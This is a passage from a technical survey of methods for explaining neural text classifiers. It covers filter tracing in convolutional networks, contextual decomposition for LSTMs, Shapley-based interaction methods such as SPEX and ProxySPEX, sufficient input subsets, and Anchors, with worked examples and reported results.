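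Part of this gap is noise. The word "crt" has a high score in the first slot of that filter, but it rarely or never occurs there next to other high-scoring words. N-grams that begin with it seldom have the highest score in a text, so training does little to correct the word's score. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone could exploit such scores to fool the classifier by inserting nonsense phrases, though they did not test this.

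The gap also arises because one filter can respond to several families of phrases, each of which relies on different slots. Jacovi and colleagues took all the n-grams above a filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot scores. They used mean shift, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and does not need the number of groups in advance. A positive filter trained on Yelp reviews had two groups:

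| Share of n-grams | Average slot scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.75, 1.97, 2.79 | "am so grateful", "also well worth", "was super intriguing" |
| 17% | 2.87, 2.17, 0.12 | "go wrong pairing", "go wrong bringing", "go wrong when" |

"Go wrong" counts as praise here because it nearly always follows "can't" or "won't" in Yelp reviews. The filter spans only three words, so it gives "go wrong when" the same score in "you can't go wrong when" as in "things go wrong when". Highlighting "go wrong" in a positive review would therefore be faithful to the network, even if it looks implausible.

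### Negative n-grams

Some words lower a filter's score instead of raising it. To find them, Jacovi and colleagues took high-scoring n-grams and searched for n-grams below the threshold that differed by a single word. These examples come from one positive filter of the electronics network:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
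| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

The phrase "'m really upset" scores low mainly because it lacks a word like "pleased". "'m not pleased" contains "pleased", which contributes its full 5.05, but the negative score for "not" cancels much of it. Jacovi and colleagues find such cases by leaving out the negative slot scores and checking whether the rest would pass the threshold. Without "not", the other two words of "'m not pleased" score 7.64.

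The filter can only add up separate word scores, so it subtracts the same 3.40 for "not" whether the next word is "pleased" or "good". The subtraction only weakens the phrase as evidence for "positive". To treat the phrase as evidence for "negative", the network needs another filter that responds to the negated phrase.

The traced list can also omit negated phrases. If "not" lowers an n-gram's score far enough, the pooling step selects a different n-gram and the negated phrase is left out, even though "not" may have changed the label. A complete explanation would have to include these near misses, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest marking them.

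### Networks with a hidden layer

Purity thresholds require each filter to have one fixed weight per class. Many convolutional classifiers have a hidden layer between the pooled values and the class scores, so the same filter can count towards a class in one text and against it in another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, had a network of this kind and could not use the purity method. For their study, which asked people to work with explanations, they developed **Grad-CAM-Text**, based on a method for images. It weights each pooled value by the slope of the class score:

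$$E_{c,j} = \max\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial m_j},\,0\right)\cdot m_j$$

In a network without a hidden layer, the slope is $W_{cj}$, and the formula gives the exact contribution of every filter that counts towards the class. With a hidden layer, the formula holds only for small changes around the current text. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the evidence against the class.

To choose phrases, the method scores each word by adding up the effects of all the winning n-grams that contain it. It then selects the non-overlapping n-grams whose words have the highest combined scores. This favours long n-grams, because the effect of an isolated four-word n-gram is counted four times and that of a two-word one only twice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used filters of two, three and four words, and all six phrases returned in their printed example have four words.

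In the example, the network gave a review of a kitchen tool a 0.514 probability of being positive. One of the top phrases for "positive" was "comfortably in my hand", from the sentence "The handles didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The winning window starts just after "didn't fit", so it excludes the negation.

**Relevance propagation**, which shares out the class score backwards through the network, also works with hidden layers. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ adds to the input of unit $j$, then unit $i$ receives this part of the relevance of unit $j$:

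$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Arras and colleagues tested the scores on their newsgroup classifier, which had 800 two-word filters. They blanked out words one by one, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy on posts the network had initially labelled correctly fell faster than when they ordered the words by squared gradients or at random. For wrongly labelled posts, they first blanked out the words with the most negative relevance for the true class, and accuracy rose. This suggests that the signs of the scores are meaningful.

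Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze stop the propagation at the pooled values, where each score belongs to a filter, and add up the scores of all the filters whose pooled values came from the same n-gram. When there are several classes, they take the n-gram's contribution to one class and subtract its average contribution to the others. In the question "who was the star witness at the senate watergate hearings?", the word "who" contributed 0.37 to the class for questions about people and −0.14 on average to the five other classes, so its relevance was 0.51.

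Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also change the propagation rule, because dividing by a negative total reverses the signs of the shares. Suppose four inputs add −3, 2, 1 and −1 to a unit, for a total of −1. Dividing by the total gives shares of 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowered the unit most gets the largest positive share. They divide by the sum of the absolute values instead, which gives −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14. But the reversed signs are a problem only if one multiplies the shares by a positive number, such as the probability after softmax. Multiplying them by the raw score, −1, restores the correct signs. The new shares also no longer add up to 1, so the scores are no longer tied to the size of the output.

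Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze then look for the n-grams that the decision depended on. They switch off the n-grams that support the label, starting with the weakest, by setting the pooled values of their filters to zero. The sufficient set contains the n-grams that must stay on to keep the label while all the opposing n-grams are active. An n-gram is necessary if switching it off alone changes the label. In "soggy and not good", the phrase "not good" was both sufficient and necessary. In "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient for the class of questions about numbers, but no n-gram was necessary because others could replace "how tall".

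The search also exposed a weakness in a sentiment classifier trained on only 2,250 sentences. The classifier labelled "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" negative, and the necessary n-gram was "not". When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze deleted that word, the label changed to positive.

Switching off a filter is different from masking the words it picked. If someone masks the words, the filter picks its next-best n-gram, which may support the same label. An n-gram can therefore be necessary by this definition even when masking its words leaves the label unchanged. (How few words are enough for a decision is a question for any classifier, with its own methods.)

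### What changes in a transformer

This tracing works because a window's score depends only on the words inside it. In a transformer, self-attention mixes information from the whole text into every token's vector. There may also be no pooling step to trace. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, explain that transformer classifiers usually predict the label from a single vector that gathers information about the whole sentence. This vector belongs to a special token at the start of the text in BERT, and to the last token before the label in decoder-only models.

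Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how much of each vector in BERT depends on the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth, which is the last. In the last two layers, for 30% of the vectors, another token contributed more than the one at the vector's own position. Still, most of the context came from nearby words, and a linear mapping could recover 93% of the original tokens from the final vectors. A position in the last layer can therefore reasonably be used to locate a region of the text, but its score also depends on words elsewhere.

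Convolutional filters can also be used on top of a transformer. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, did this with a small Chinese BERT and 28,386 social media posts about COVID. The labels came from a censorship filter that also returns the banned phrases it finds, so the right answers were known. The highest-scoring n-grams identified five of the common banned phrases, including "Wuhan virus" and "Provincial party secretary". But Ayers and colleagues warn that a phrase's vectors also contain information from other tokens. Tracing a pooled value finds the right position, but it can't show how much of the score came from elsewhere in the post.

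Researchers still use max-pooling over the activations of large language models, and the same limit applies there. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), max-pooling was the best way to combine token vectors for detecting social and governance topics, while the last token's vector worked best for environmental ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that max-pooling did worse than the last token in every comparison, but its detectors were fitted only to last tokens.

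In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a second network to break down the token vectors of a BERT news classifier into 6,144 features, only eight of which are active for any token. Their tool shows snippets of text that activate a feature, similar to a list of a filter's top n-grams. When users copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature did not always respond as it had in the original text, because words outside the snippet had influenced it. The tool can also rank features by the share of their activating texts that the classifier assigns to a given class, which is effectively purity with the threshold at zero. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that this ranking shows only correlation, so a highly ranked feature may have no effect on the label.

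## How is a phrase scored when its words change each other's meaning?

A convolutional filter subtracts the same amount for "not" whether the next word is "good" or "pleased". Recurrent networks and transformers have no such restriction, and any explanation that adds up separate word scores will misdescribe them. The invented review "the plot was not good" shows by how much. Its interaction follows from the probabilities of "negative" with both words in place, with only one of them, and with neither:

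$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{good}) + f(\text{neither}) = 0.88 - 0.65 - 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.65$$

An additive rule predicts $w_0 + w_{\text{not}} + w_{\text{good}}$ for the full sentence and drops a term for each masked word. If we put its four predictions into the formula, the terms cancel to 0 for any weights, so no pair of word scores can reproduce the four probabilities. The best additive fit, with equal weight on all four versions, misses each probability by 0.1625. It predicts 0.81 for "not" alone and 0.72 for "not good", so adding "good" appears to make the review less negative. In the classifier, adding "good" raises the probability that the review is negative from 0.65 to 0.88.

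The size of an interaction also depends on which output one measures. Suppose that two words each add 2 to the raw score of "negative" in a two-class task, regardless of the other word, so the raw scores show no interaction. Softmax converts these scores to a probability of 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone, and 0.98 with both, which creates an interaction of −0.28. The interaction in "not good" is present on both scales, but it is generally safer to look for interactions in the raw scores, as most of the methods below do.

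### Splitting an LSTM's state in two

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduces contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase by tracking its contribution through an LSTM's calculations. The method doesn't require masking or changing the network.

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, a cell $c_t$ that serves as its memory and a hidden state $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

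The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new content $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. The network computes the three gates and $g_t$ from the current word and the previous hidden state. Words interact through these products. For example, an earlier "not", stored in the hidden state, can change how much of "good" the input gate lets into the memory.

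Contextual decomposition splits both vectors into a part due to the chosen phrase and a remainder:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

All the parts start at zero, and the method updates them at every word as follows:

1. **Linearise the gates.** Each gate applies a curved function to a sum of up to four terms: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, the remainder's part, and a constant called the bias. The method divides the gate's value among these terms. For two terms $y_1$ and $y_2$, the first one's share is
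$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$
With $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, the shares are 0.396 and 0.599, and they add up to $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. This is the Shapley average over orders of arrival, applied to a few numbers inside a gate and not to the words of the sentence.
2. **Multiply out the products.** Every gate is now a sum, so a product of two gates becomes a sum of small products. Those that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go to $\beta$. Any product with a factor from outside the phrase goes to $\gamma$.
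3. **Continue to the end of the sentence.** Words after the phrase count as outside, but the phrase's part of the memory keeps passing through the forget gates.
4. **Read out the score.** If $W$ is the weight matrix of the final layer, the phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, where $T$ is the last position. Together with $W\gamma_T$, it gives the network's raw scores.

A phrase's score includes interactions among its own words but not their interactions with the rest of the sentence. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate, because splitting it brought no improvement.

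### The negation experiment

To find out whether their LSTM had learned negation, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in which people have also rated the individual phrases. They collected phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They then subtracted the scores of the negation and of the part it negates from the score of the whole phrase. This is the interaction formula with contributions instead of outputs. In the invented review, "not good" contributes 0.38, "not" alone 0.15 and "good" alone −0.42, so the interaction is 0.38 − 0.15 − (−0.42) = 0.65.

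The interaction scores for negated criticism and negated praise formed two clearly separate groups, at opposite ends of the distribution for short phrases. Of the four other methods compared, only erasure could produce interaction scores. Its two groups overlapped around zero, so it missed many of the negations.

The other comparisons scored whole phrases, which gradient times input and integrated gradients did by adding up the word scores. In "used to be my favorite", all four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then looked for reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.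 Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, erasure 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

These tests measure plausibility, since they compare a phrase's score with how people rate it. They also favour methods that measure what a word contributes by itself, which contextual decomposition comes closer to doing than erasure. Erasure gives "favorite" a negative score because the word makes "used to be my favorite" more negative, just as "good" scored +0.23 in "not good". The negation result is stronger evidence, since an LSTM that treated negations like any other words would not be expected to produce two separate groups.

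### Which phrases to score

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 unbroken phrases, too many to show a user. The user could choose the phrases, but *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) automates the choice by building phrases from the bottom up. The method is called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD).

ACD first scores every word. It extends each of the highest-scoring words by one neighbour and ranks the resulting phrases by how much the score changed. The top-ranked phrases join a tree of phrases and become candidates for further extension, until the tree covers the whole sentence. For "not very good", the tree shows "very" strengthening "good" and then "not" reversing the effect of "very good".

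The ranking uses the score of the longer phrase minus that of the shorter one. This difference still includes the new word's own effect, so a neighbouring word with a strong effect of its own ranks high even if it does not interact with the phrase. ACD also extends phrases only to adjacent words, so it can't join "lacks" to "makes up for" without including the words between them.

Singh and colleagues also extended the decomposition to convolutional networks. At a max-pooling step, the phrase keeps its share of the value from the window that scored highest in the full text. At a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the phrase's new part is the ReLU of its old part. They divide the bias between the phrase and the remainder in proportion to the size of their contributions.

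The tree can show where a classifier goes wrong. In one review that an LSTM wrongly labelled positive, ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only when the two phrases were combined, which gave a positive score. A list of word scores would not have shown this.

It is less clear that the tree adds much to the phrase scores. Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to use only explanations to tell an LSTM from a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled. On film reviews, the students did better than chance with both ACD and plain contextual decomposition, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

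### Should the surrounding words affect the score?

If an interaction is the surplus from combining two phrases, each phrase needs a score that does not depend on the other. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that contextual decomposition fails this requirement. The formula for $L(y_1)$ contains $y_2$, so when $y_1$ comes from the phrase and $y_2$ from the rest of the sentence, changing the rest changes the phrase's share. ACD drops that formula but divides the bias according to the size of both parts, so the phrase's share still depends on the rest of the sentence. The output gate is not split, which also makes the phrase's score depend on its context.

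Their remedy is to average over contexts. Replace the words around the phrase with other plausible words, measure the effect of masking the phrase, and repeat:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\bigl[f(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x} \text{ with } p \text{ masked})\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the sentence with new words in the $N$ positions around the phrase $p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such sentences. Jin and colleagues drew the new words from a small language model trained on the same data. They set $N = 10$ and took 20 samples per phrase. They call this method sampling and occlusion. It works with any classifier but needs 40 runs per phrase, or 8,400 for all the phrases of a 20-word sentence. A second version applies the same sampling inside contextual decomposition.

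They compared the scores with the human ratings of phrases in the film-review collection. These are the correlations:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the phrase from the sentence | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Feeding in the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| GradSHAP, an additive method | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Sampling with contextual decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 |
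| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |

On BERT, sampling raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.60 for contextual decomposition and from 0.41 to 0.66 for erasure. On the LSTM, feeding in the phrase by itself worked as well as sampling and took only one run. An additive method also came close on BERT, which suggests that most of the rated phrases do not depend heavily on interactions between their words. Scores that ignore context also have an advantage on this test, because each phrase has one rating, whatever sentence it appears in.

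Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such a score describes a model's average behaviour. It can show that "favorite" usually counts as praise, but someone who wants to know why a particular review was labelled negative also needs the word's effect in that review. Averaging is an advantage when the goal is to find general rules. They extracted "a sister" followed by a person's name as a pattern for siblings from an LSTM that classifies relations between people, and this pattern is much like those from *LISA*. Plain contextual decomposition failed on the same sentence.

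### From pairs to every combination of words

Contextual decomposition needs rules for each kind of layer, and all the methods so far score unbroken phrases. Another line of work treats the classifier as a sealed box and looks for interactions among any words, adjacent or not. The natural starting point is the Shapley value. For two words $i$ and $j$, the Shapley interaction index averages their interaction over every set $S$ of other words that might already be in place:

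$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i,j\}) - f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S\cup\{j\}) + f(S)\bigr]$$

Several variants extend the idea to larger sets. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, covers all sets up to a chosen size and equals the ordinary Shapley values when that size is one. The faithful Shapley index consists of the scores that together best predict the classifier's output on the masked versions, weighted as in the Shapley regression.

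The number of model runs rises quickly with the length of the text. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the exact formula for the faithful index needs the output for every subset of the words, which is about a million runs for 20 words and a trillion for 40. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but the method must still fit a score for every candidate set. With sets of up to four words, a 20-word text has 6,195 candidates and a 100-word text about 4.1 million. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 inputs. In their experiments on reviews, they could score sets of up to four words in texts of up to 15 words, sets of up to three in texts of up to 31, and pairs in texts of up to 63.

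### SPEX

Kang and colleagues avoid listing the candidates. Their example is "Her acting never fails to impress", where additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although only the combination is praise. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, writes the classifier's output on a masked text $m$ as a sum with one term for each set of words $T$:

$$f(m) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap m|}\,F(T)$$

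Here $|T \cap m|$ is the number of words of $T$ that remain unmasked, and the numbers $F(T)$ are Fourier coefficients. In the "not good" example, they are 0.5275 for the empty set, −0.2375 for "not", 0.0475 for "good" and 0.1625 for the pair. The coefficient for the pair is a quarter of the interaction, and it is also the size of the best additive rule's error on every version of the sentence.

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ coefficients. Kang and colleagues rely on two regularities: only a few coefficients are large, and those usually involve fewer than five words. The search for them works like this:

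1. Run the classifier on 256 masked versions of the text, chosen so that a Fourier transform of the outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins. Each bin holds the sum of its coefficients. Because large ones are rare, many bins contain only one.
2. To find out which words that coefficient belongs to, switch a selected group of words in every mask, from masked to unmasked or the reverse, and run the classifier again. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
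3. Repeat with other groups. The resulting series of signs identifies the set, somewhat like a barcode. Small coefficients in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs, so the groups follow an error-correcting code, a scheme from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which may leave a single large one in other bins, and search again.

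SPEX does this with three independent sets of masks, and the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The design saves no runs on very short texts, since an 11-word text has only 2,048 masked versions and the standard settings require 16,128 runs.

Kang and colleagues tested it on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured how well the fitted sum predicted the classifier's raw score on 10,000 new random maskings of each review. The measure is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average:

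| Words in review | Runs of the classifier (approx.) | SPEX | LIME | Best interaction index they could compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 128–255 | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 | none |
| 1,024–2,047 | 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | none |

Interactions clearly matter to this classifier, even in long reviews. But for the longest reviews, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average and left 29% of the variation unexplained. Kang and colleagues call this measure, $R^2$, faithfulness, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning. Random masking removes about half the words, so a high $R^2$ shows that the sum describes the classifier's behaviour on texts with many words missing. The sum may still be inaccurate for texts close to the original, where LIME concentrates.

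SPEX's advantage also held on two question-answering datasets with a small Llama model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, SPEX reached 0.87 and LIME 0.38 with 8 to 15 sentences as the inputs. With 64 to 127 sentences, the gap shrank, with SPEX at 0.63 and LIME at 0.53.

One case study used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX linked the error to an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" along with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar puzzle. For a Llama model that made the same mistake, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence,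 about the strain that pulling the lever might cause. That sentence should have made the right answer easier, but deleting it raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are feasible with DistilBERT but not with a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using a third regularity, which is that when a set of words has a large interaction, the smaller sets within it tend to have large coefficients too. They removed one word at a time from each of the sets with the largest coefficients, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

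Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If a label depends on two words both being present, the Fourier transform gives each single word a coefficient as large as the pair's. The pattern is still useful because decision trees learn such structures well. A tree can test for "never" first, and test for "fails" only if "never" is present.

ProxySPEX runs the classifier on random maskings of the text and trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the classifier again, and keeps the largest. Keeping about 200 was enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit. Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a 100-word text, which implies about 2,000 for ProxySPEX. On reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX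 was about three times faster overall than SPEX at the same $R^2$, and it predicted the outputs better than an additive model with the same number of runs.

The trees do badly when a group of words has a large interaction but none of its smaller subsets does. Butler and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial function built from ten five-word interactions whose smaller subsets had no effect. A user can detect this failure by checking $R^2$ on new maskings before trusting the interactions.

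A harder problem is that few people can make sense of 200 coefficients. They are easy to convert into Shapley or other interaction scores, but the user must again choose a comparison, because the interaction of "not" and "good" with every other word masked can differ from their average interaction across all maskings. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) judges SPEX highly transferable between models but notes that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets. It adds that researchers find complex combinations of words hard to interpret, and that SPEX does not lead to concrete steps for improving a model's reasoning.

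### Grouping interacting tokens into spans

Merging interactions into phrases can make them easier to read. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) did this for tasks that compare two texts, such as checking a claim against evidence. The procedure, as Sun describes it, starts from a table of scores $a_{ij}$, one for each pair of tokens. These scores can come from second-order gradients, which measure how much the slope for one token changes as another token changes. The score for $i$ given $j$ may differ from the score for $j$ given $i$.

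The tokens then become points in a network, and the scores become the strengths of the links between them. The Louvain community detection algorithm looks for groups of tokens that are more strongly linked to one another than expected by chance. It starts with every token in its own group, moves tokens between groups as long as this improves the division, then merges each group into a single point and repeats. Neighbouring tokens within a group form spans, and the result is a list of span pairs, each with a strength.

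In Sun's fact-checking example, single-token scores could highlight "USA" and "California", and token pairs could link them. Span pairs can link "the most populous county in the USA" in one text to "Los Angeles County" in the other, a match that a reader can check quickly. Span pairs suit matches between distant phrases, which ACD cannot represent.

The algorithm does not use grammar, however, so a span may begin or end in the middle of a phrase. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* reports only "modest success" at extracting the spans automatically. When Sun compared single tokens, token pairs and span pairs, the span pairs did best on most measures. The span pairs also showed a trade-off between agreement with the spans that people had marked and comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted text is removed.

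## How few words are enough to produce the same decision?

Scoring words and their interactions can produce hundreds of numbers for one text. A shorter explanation lists a few words that are enough for the classifier to make the same decision when all the others are masked. The classifier processes these words together, so the explanation already includes their interactions. Anyone can check it by running the classifier once on the masked text.

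### Masking words until the decision fails

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, call such a set of words a sufficient input subset. They treat a decision as an output $f(x)$ that reaches a threshold $\tau$. For a text that reaches it, they look for subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that share no words and meet three criteria:

1. Each subset is sufficient, so $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$, where $x_{S_k}$ is the text with every word outside $S_k$ masked.
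2. Each subset is minimal, so no smaller set of words taken from it reaches $\tau$.
3. The collection is complete, so masking all of its subsets leaves a text that scores below $\tau$.

A text has far too many subsets to try them all. Carter and colleagues use a backward search instead:

1. Mask each word in turn and run the classifier each time. Then mask for good the word whose absence leaves the highest score.
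2. Repeat this with the remaining words until the whole text is masked, keeping a record of the order.
3. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored words are the first subset.
4. Mask that subset and search the other words in the same way. Stop when they no longer reach $\tau$ together.

The search has to continue after the score first drops below the threshold, because removing a word that opposes the decision can raise the score again.

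In the invented review "the plot was not good", the search first masks "the", "plot" and "was", which has no effect. Masking "good" would then leave a probability of 0.65 for "negative", while masking "not" would leave 0.08, so the search masks "good" next and "not" last. With a threshold of 0.6, it then restores only "not", which is enough to reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it also restores "good". With a threshold of 0.5, it returns no words, because the fully masked sentence already reaches the threshold.

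For a text of 100 words, the first search takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 runs of the classifier, and each further subset takes nearly as many. The runs within each step can be processed as one batch, so each subset takes about 100 batches.

Carter and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that removing any single word from a returned subset drops the score below $\tau$, because even the least harmful removal did so at the search's next step. This is weaker than the second criterion, since removing two words at once might still keep the score at or above $\tau$. Suppose that words A, B and C together score 0.80, A alone scores 0.75, A with either of the others scores 0.30, B with C scores 0.40, and B and C score little alone. With a threshold of 0.7, the search masks A first and returns all three words, although A was enough. The second guarantee is that masking all the returned subsets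 together changes the decision, so the collection can't miss all of the evidence. However, each word can belong to only one subset, so the collection may not show where sufficient subsets overlap.

The result also depends on how words are masked. Carter and colleagues replaced each masked word's vector with the average of all the word vectors in the vocabulary. When they masked 10,000 randomly chosen words, the average changed the output about as little as substituting random words did. Using a vector of zeros, using a padding token and deleting the words all changed it more, which suggests that the network treats those changes as information.

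### Subsets from beer reviews

Carter and colleagues tried the method on LSTMs that predict how reviewers rated a beer's aroma, appearance and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a predicted aroma rating of 0.85 or more as a positive decision and 0.45 or less as a negative one. Most reviews had one or two sufficient subsets, and the median subset contained 3.9% of the review's words.

They then ranked each review's words with LIME, integrated gradients and erasure. When they kept only as many top-ranked words as the sufficient subset contained, the predicted rating often fell far below 0.85. When they added words until the rating reached 0.85, erasure needed a median of 5.1% of the text, LIME 7.2% and integrated gradients 7.7%. In the worst case, integrated gradients needed 90% of a review, while the longest sufficient subset took up 17%.

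The backward search was bound to do well, because it looks directly for what this comparison measures. Two of the other methods were also at a disadvantage. Carter and colleagues ranked words by the absolute size of their integrated gradients, so words that lowered the rating ranked alongside words that raised it. Their version of LIME deleted words instead of masking them with the average vector. Erasure had neither problem, and its sets were only about a third longer than the backward search's. Networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA provided a more independent check, since biologists already know many of the binding patterns. Across 422 datasets, the sufficient subsets matched the known patterns more closely than the other methods' selections did.

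In 994 beer reviews, people had marked the sentences that describe each aspect. The LSTM's rating often changed when its input was only those sentences, which suggests that it also relied on other text. In one review, the rating fell from 0.93 to 0.62. The sufficient subsets tended to lie inside the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the rating, but the correlation was only 0.49. Carter and colleagues conclude that the LSTM bases many decisions on text that people would not choose, so a mismatch with human judgement does not show that the subset is wrong.

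To describe the LSTM's general behaviour, they grouped the subsets from many reviews. They compared subsets using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if two subsets contain the same words and 1 if they share none. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then grouped subsets in dense regions and left out isolated ones. One group for positive aroma contained "grapefruit mango pineapple", another "creme brulee decadent", and a third "smell amazing wonderful". The groups for negative aroma contained "vomit", "awful", "skunky skunky" and "budweiser rice".

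The same procedure can compare two classifiers. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network that predicted aroma about as accurately as the LSTM. When they gave each network the subsets extracted from the other, its prediction usually did not reach the threshold, so the two networks relied on different evidence. They also clustered the subsets from both networks together. The clusters "delicious", "very nice" and "wow" came entirely from the convolutional network, while 70% of a cluster around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. "Delicious" describes taste, so the convolutional network had apparently not learned to separate praise for the aroma from praise for the beer, a problem that its accuracy did not reveal.

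### Anchors

A sufficient input subset is tested on only one altered text, in which every other word is masked. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) requires the decision to stay the same when the other words are changed in many different ways. Its example is an LSTM that labels "This movie is not bad" positive. LIME gives "not" a positive score in this sentence, which might mislead a reader into expecting the word to count as praise in others. The anchor is the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the label is almost always positive.

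Let $A$ be a set of words from the text $x$, and let $z$ be a random variant of the text that keeps them. With $f$ now standing for the label and not the score, $A$ is an anchor if

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\bigr] \ge 0.95$$

This probability is the anchor's precision. The whole text is always an anchor, so the method also needs a criterion that favors short anchors. It uses coverage, the probability that a random variant contains the words of $A$ when they are not held fixed. Among the sets with enough precision, the method searches for the one with the highest coverage.

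The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. Measuring every candidate's precision accurately would take too many runs, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull generates one variant and checks its label. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every candidate and draws new variants for the current leader and its closest rival until it can tell which is more precise. It carries the ten best rules into each round so that one bad choice doesn't ruin the search. An explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

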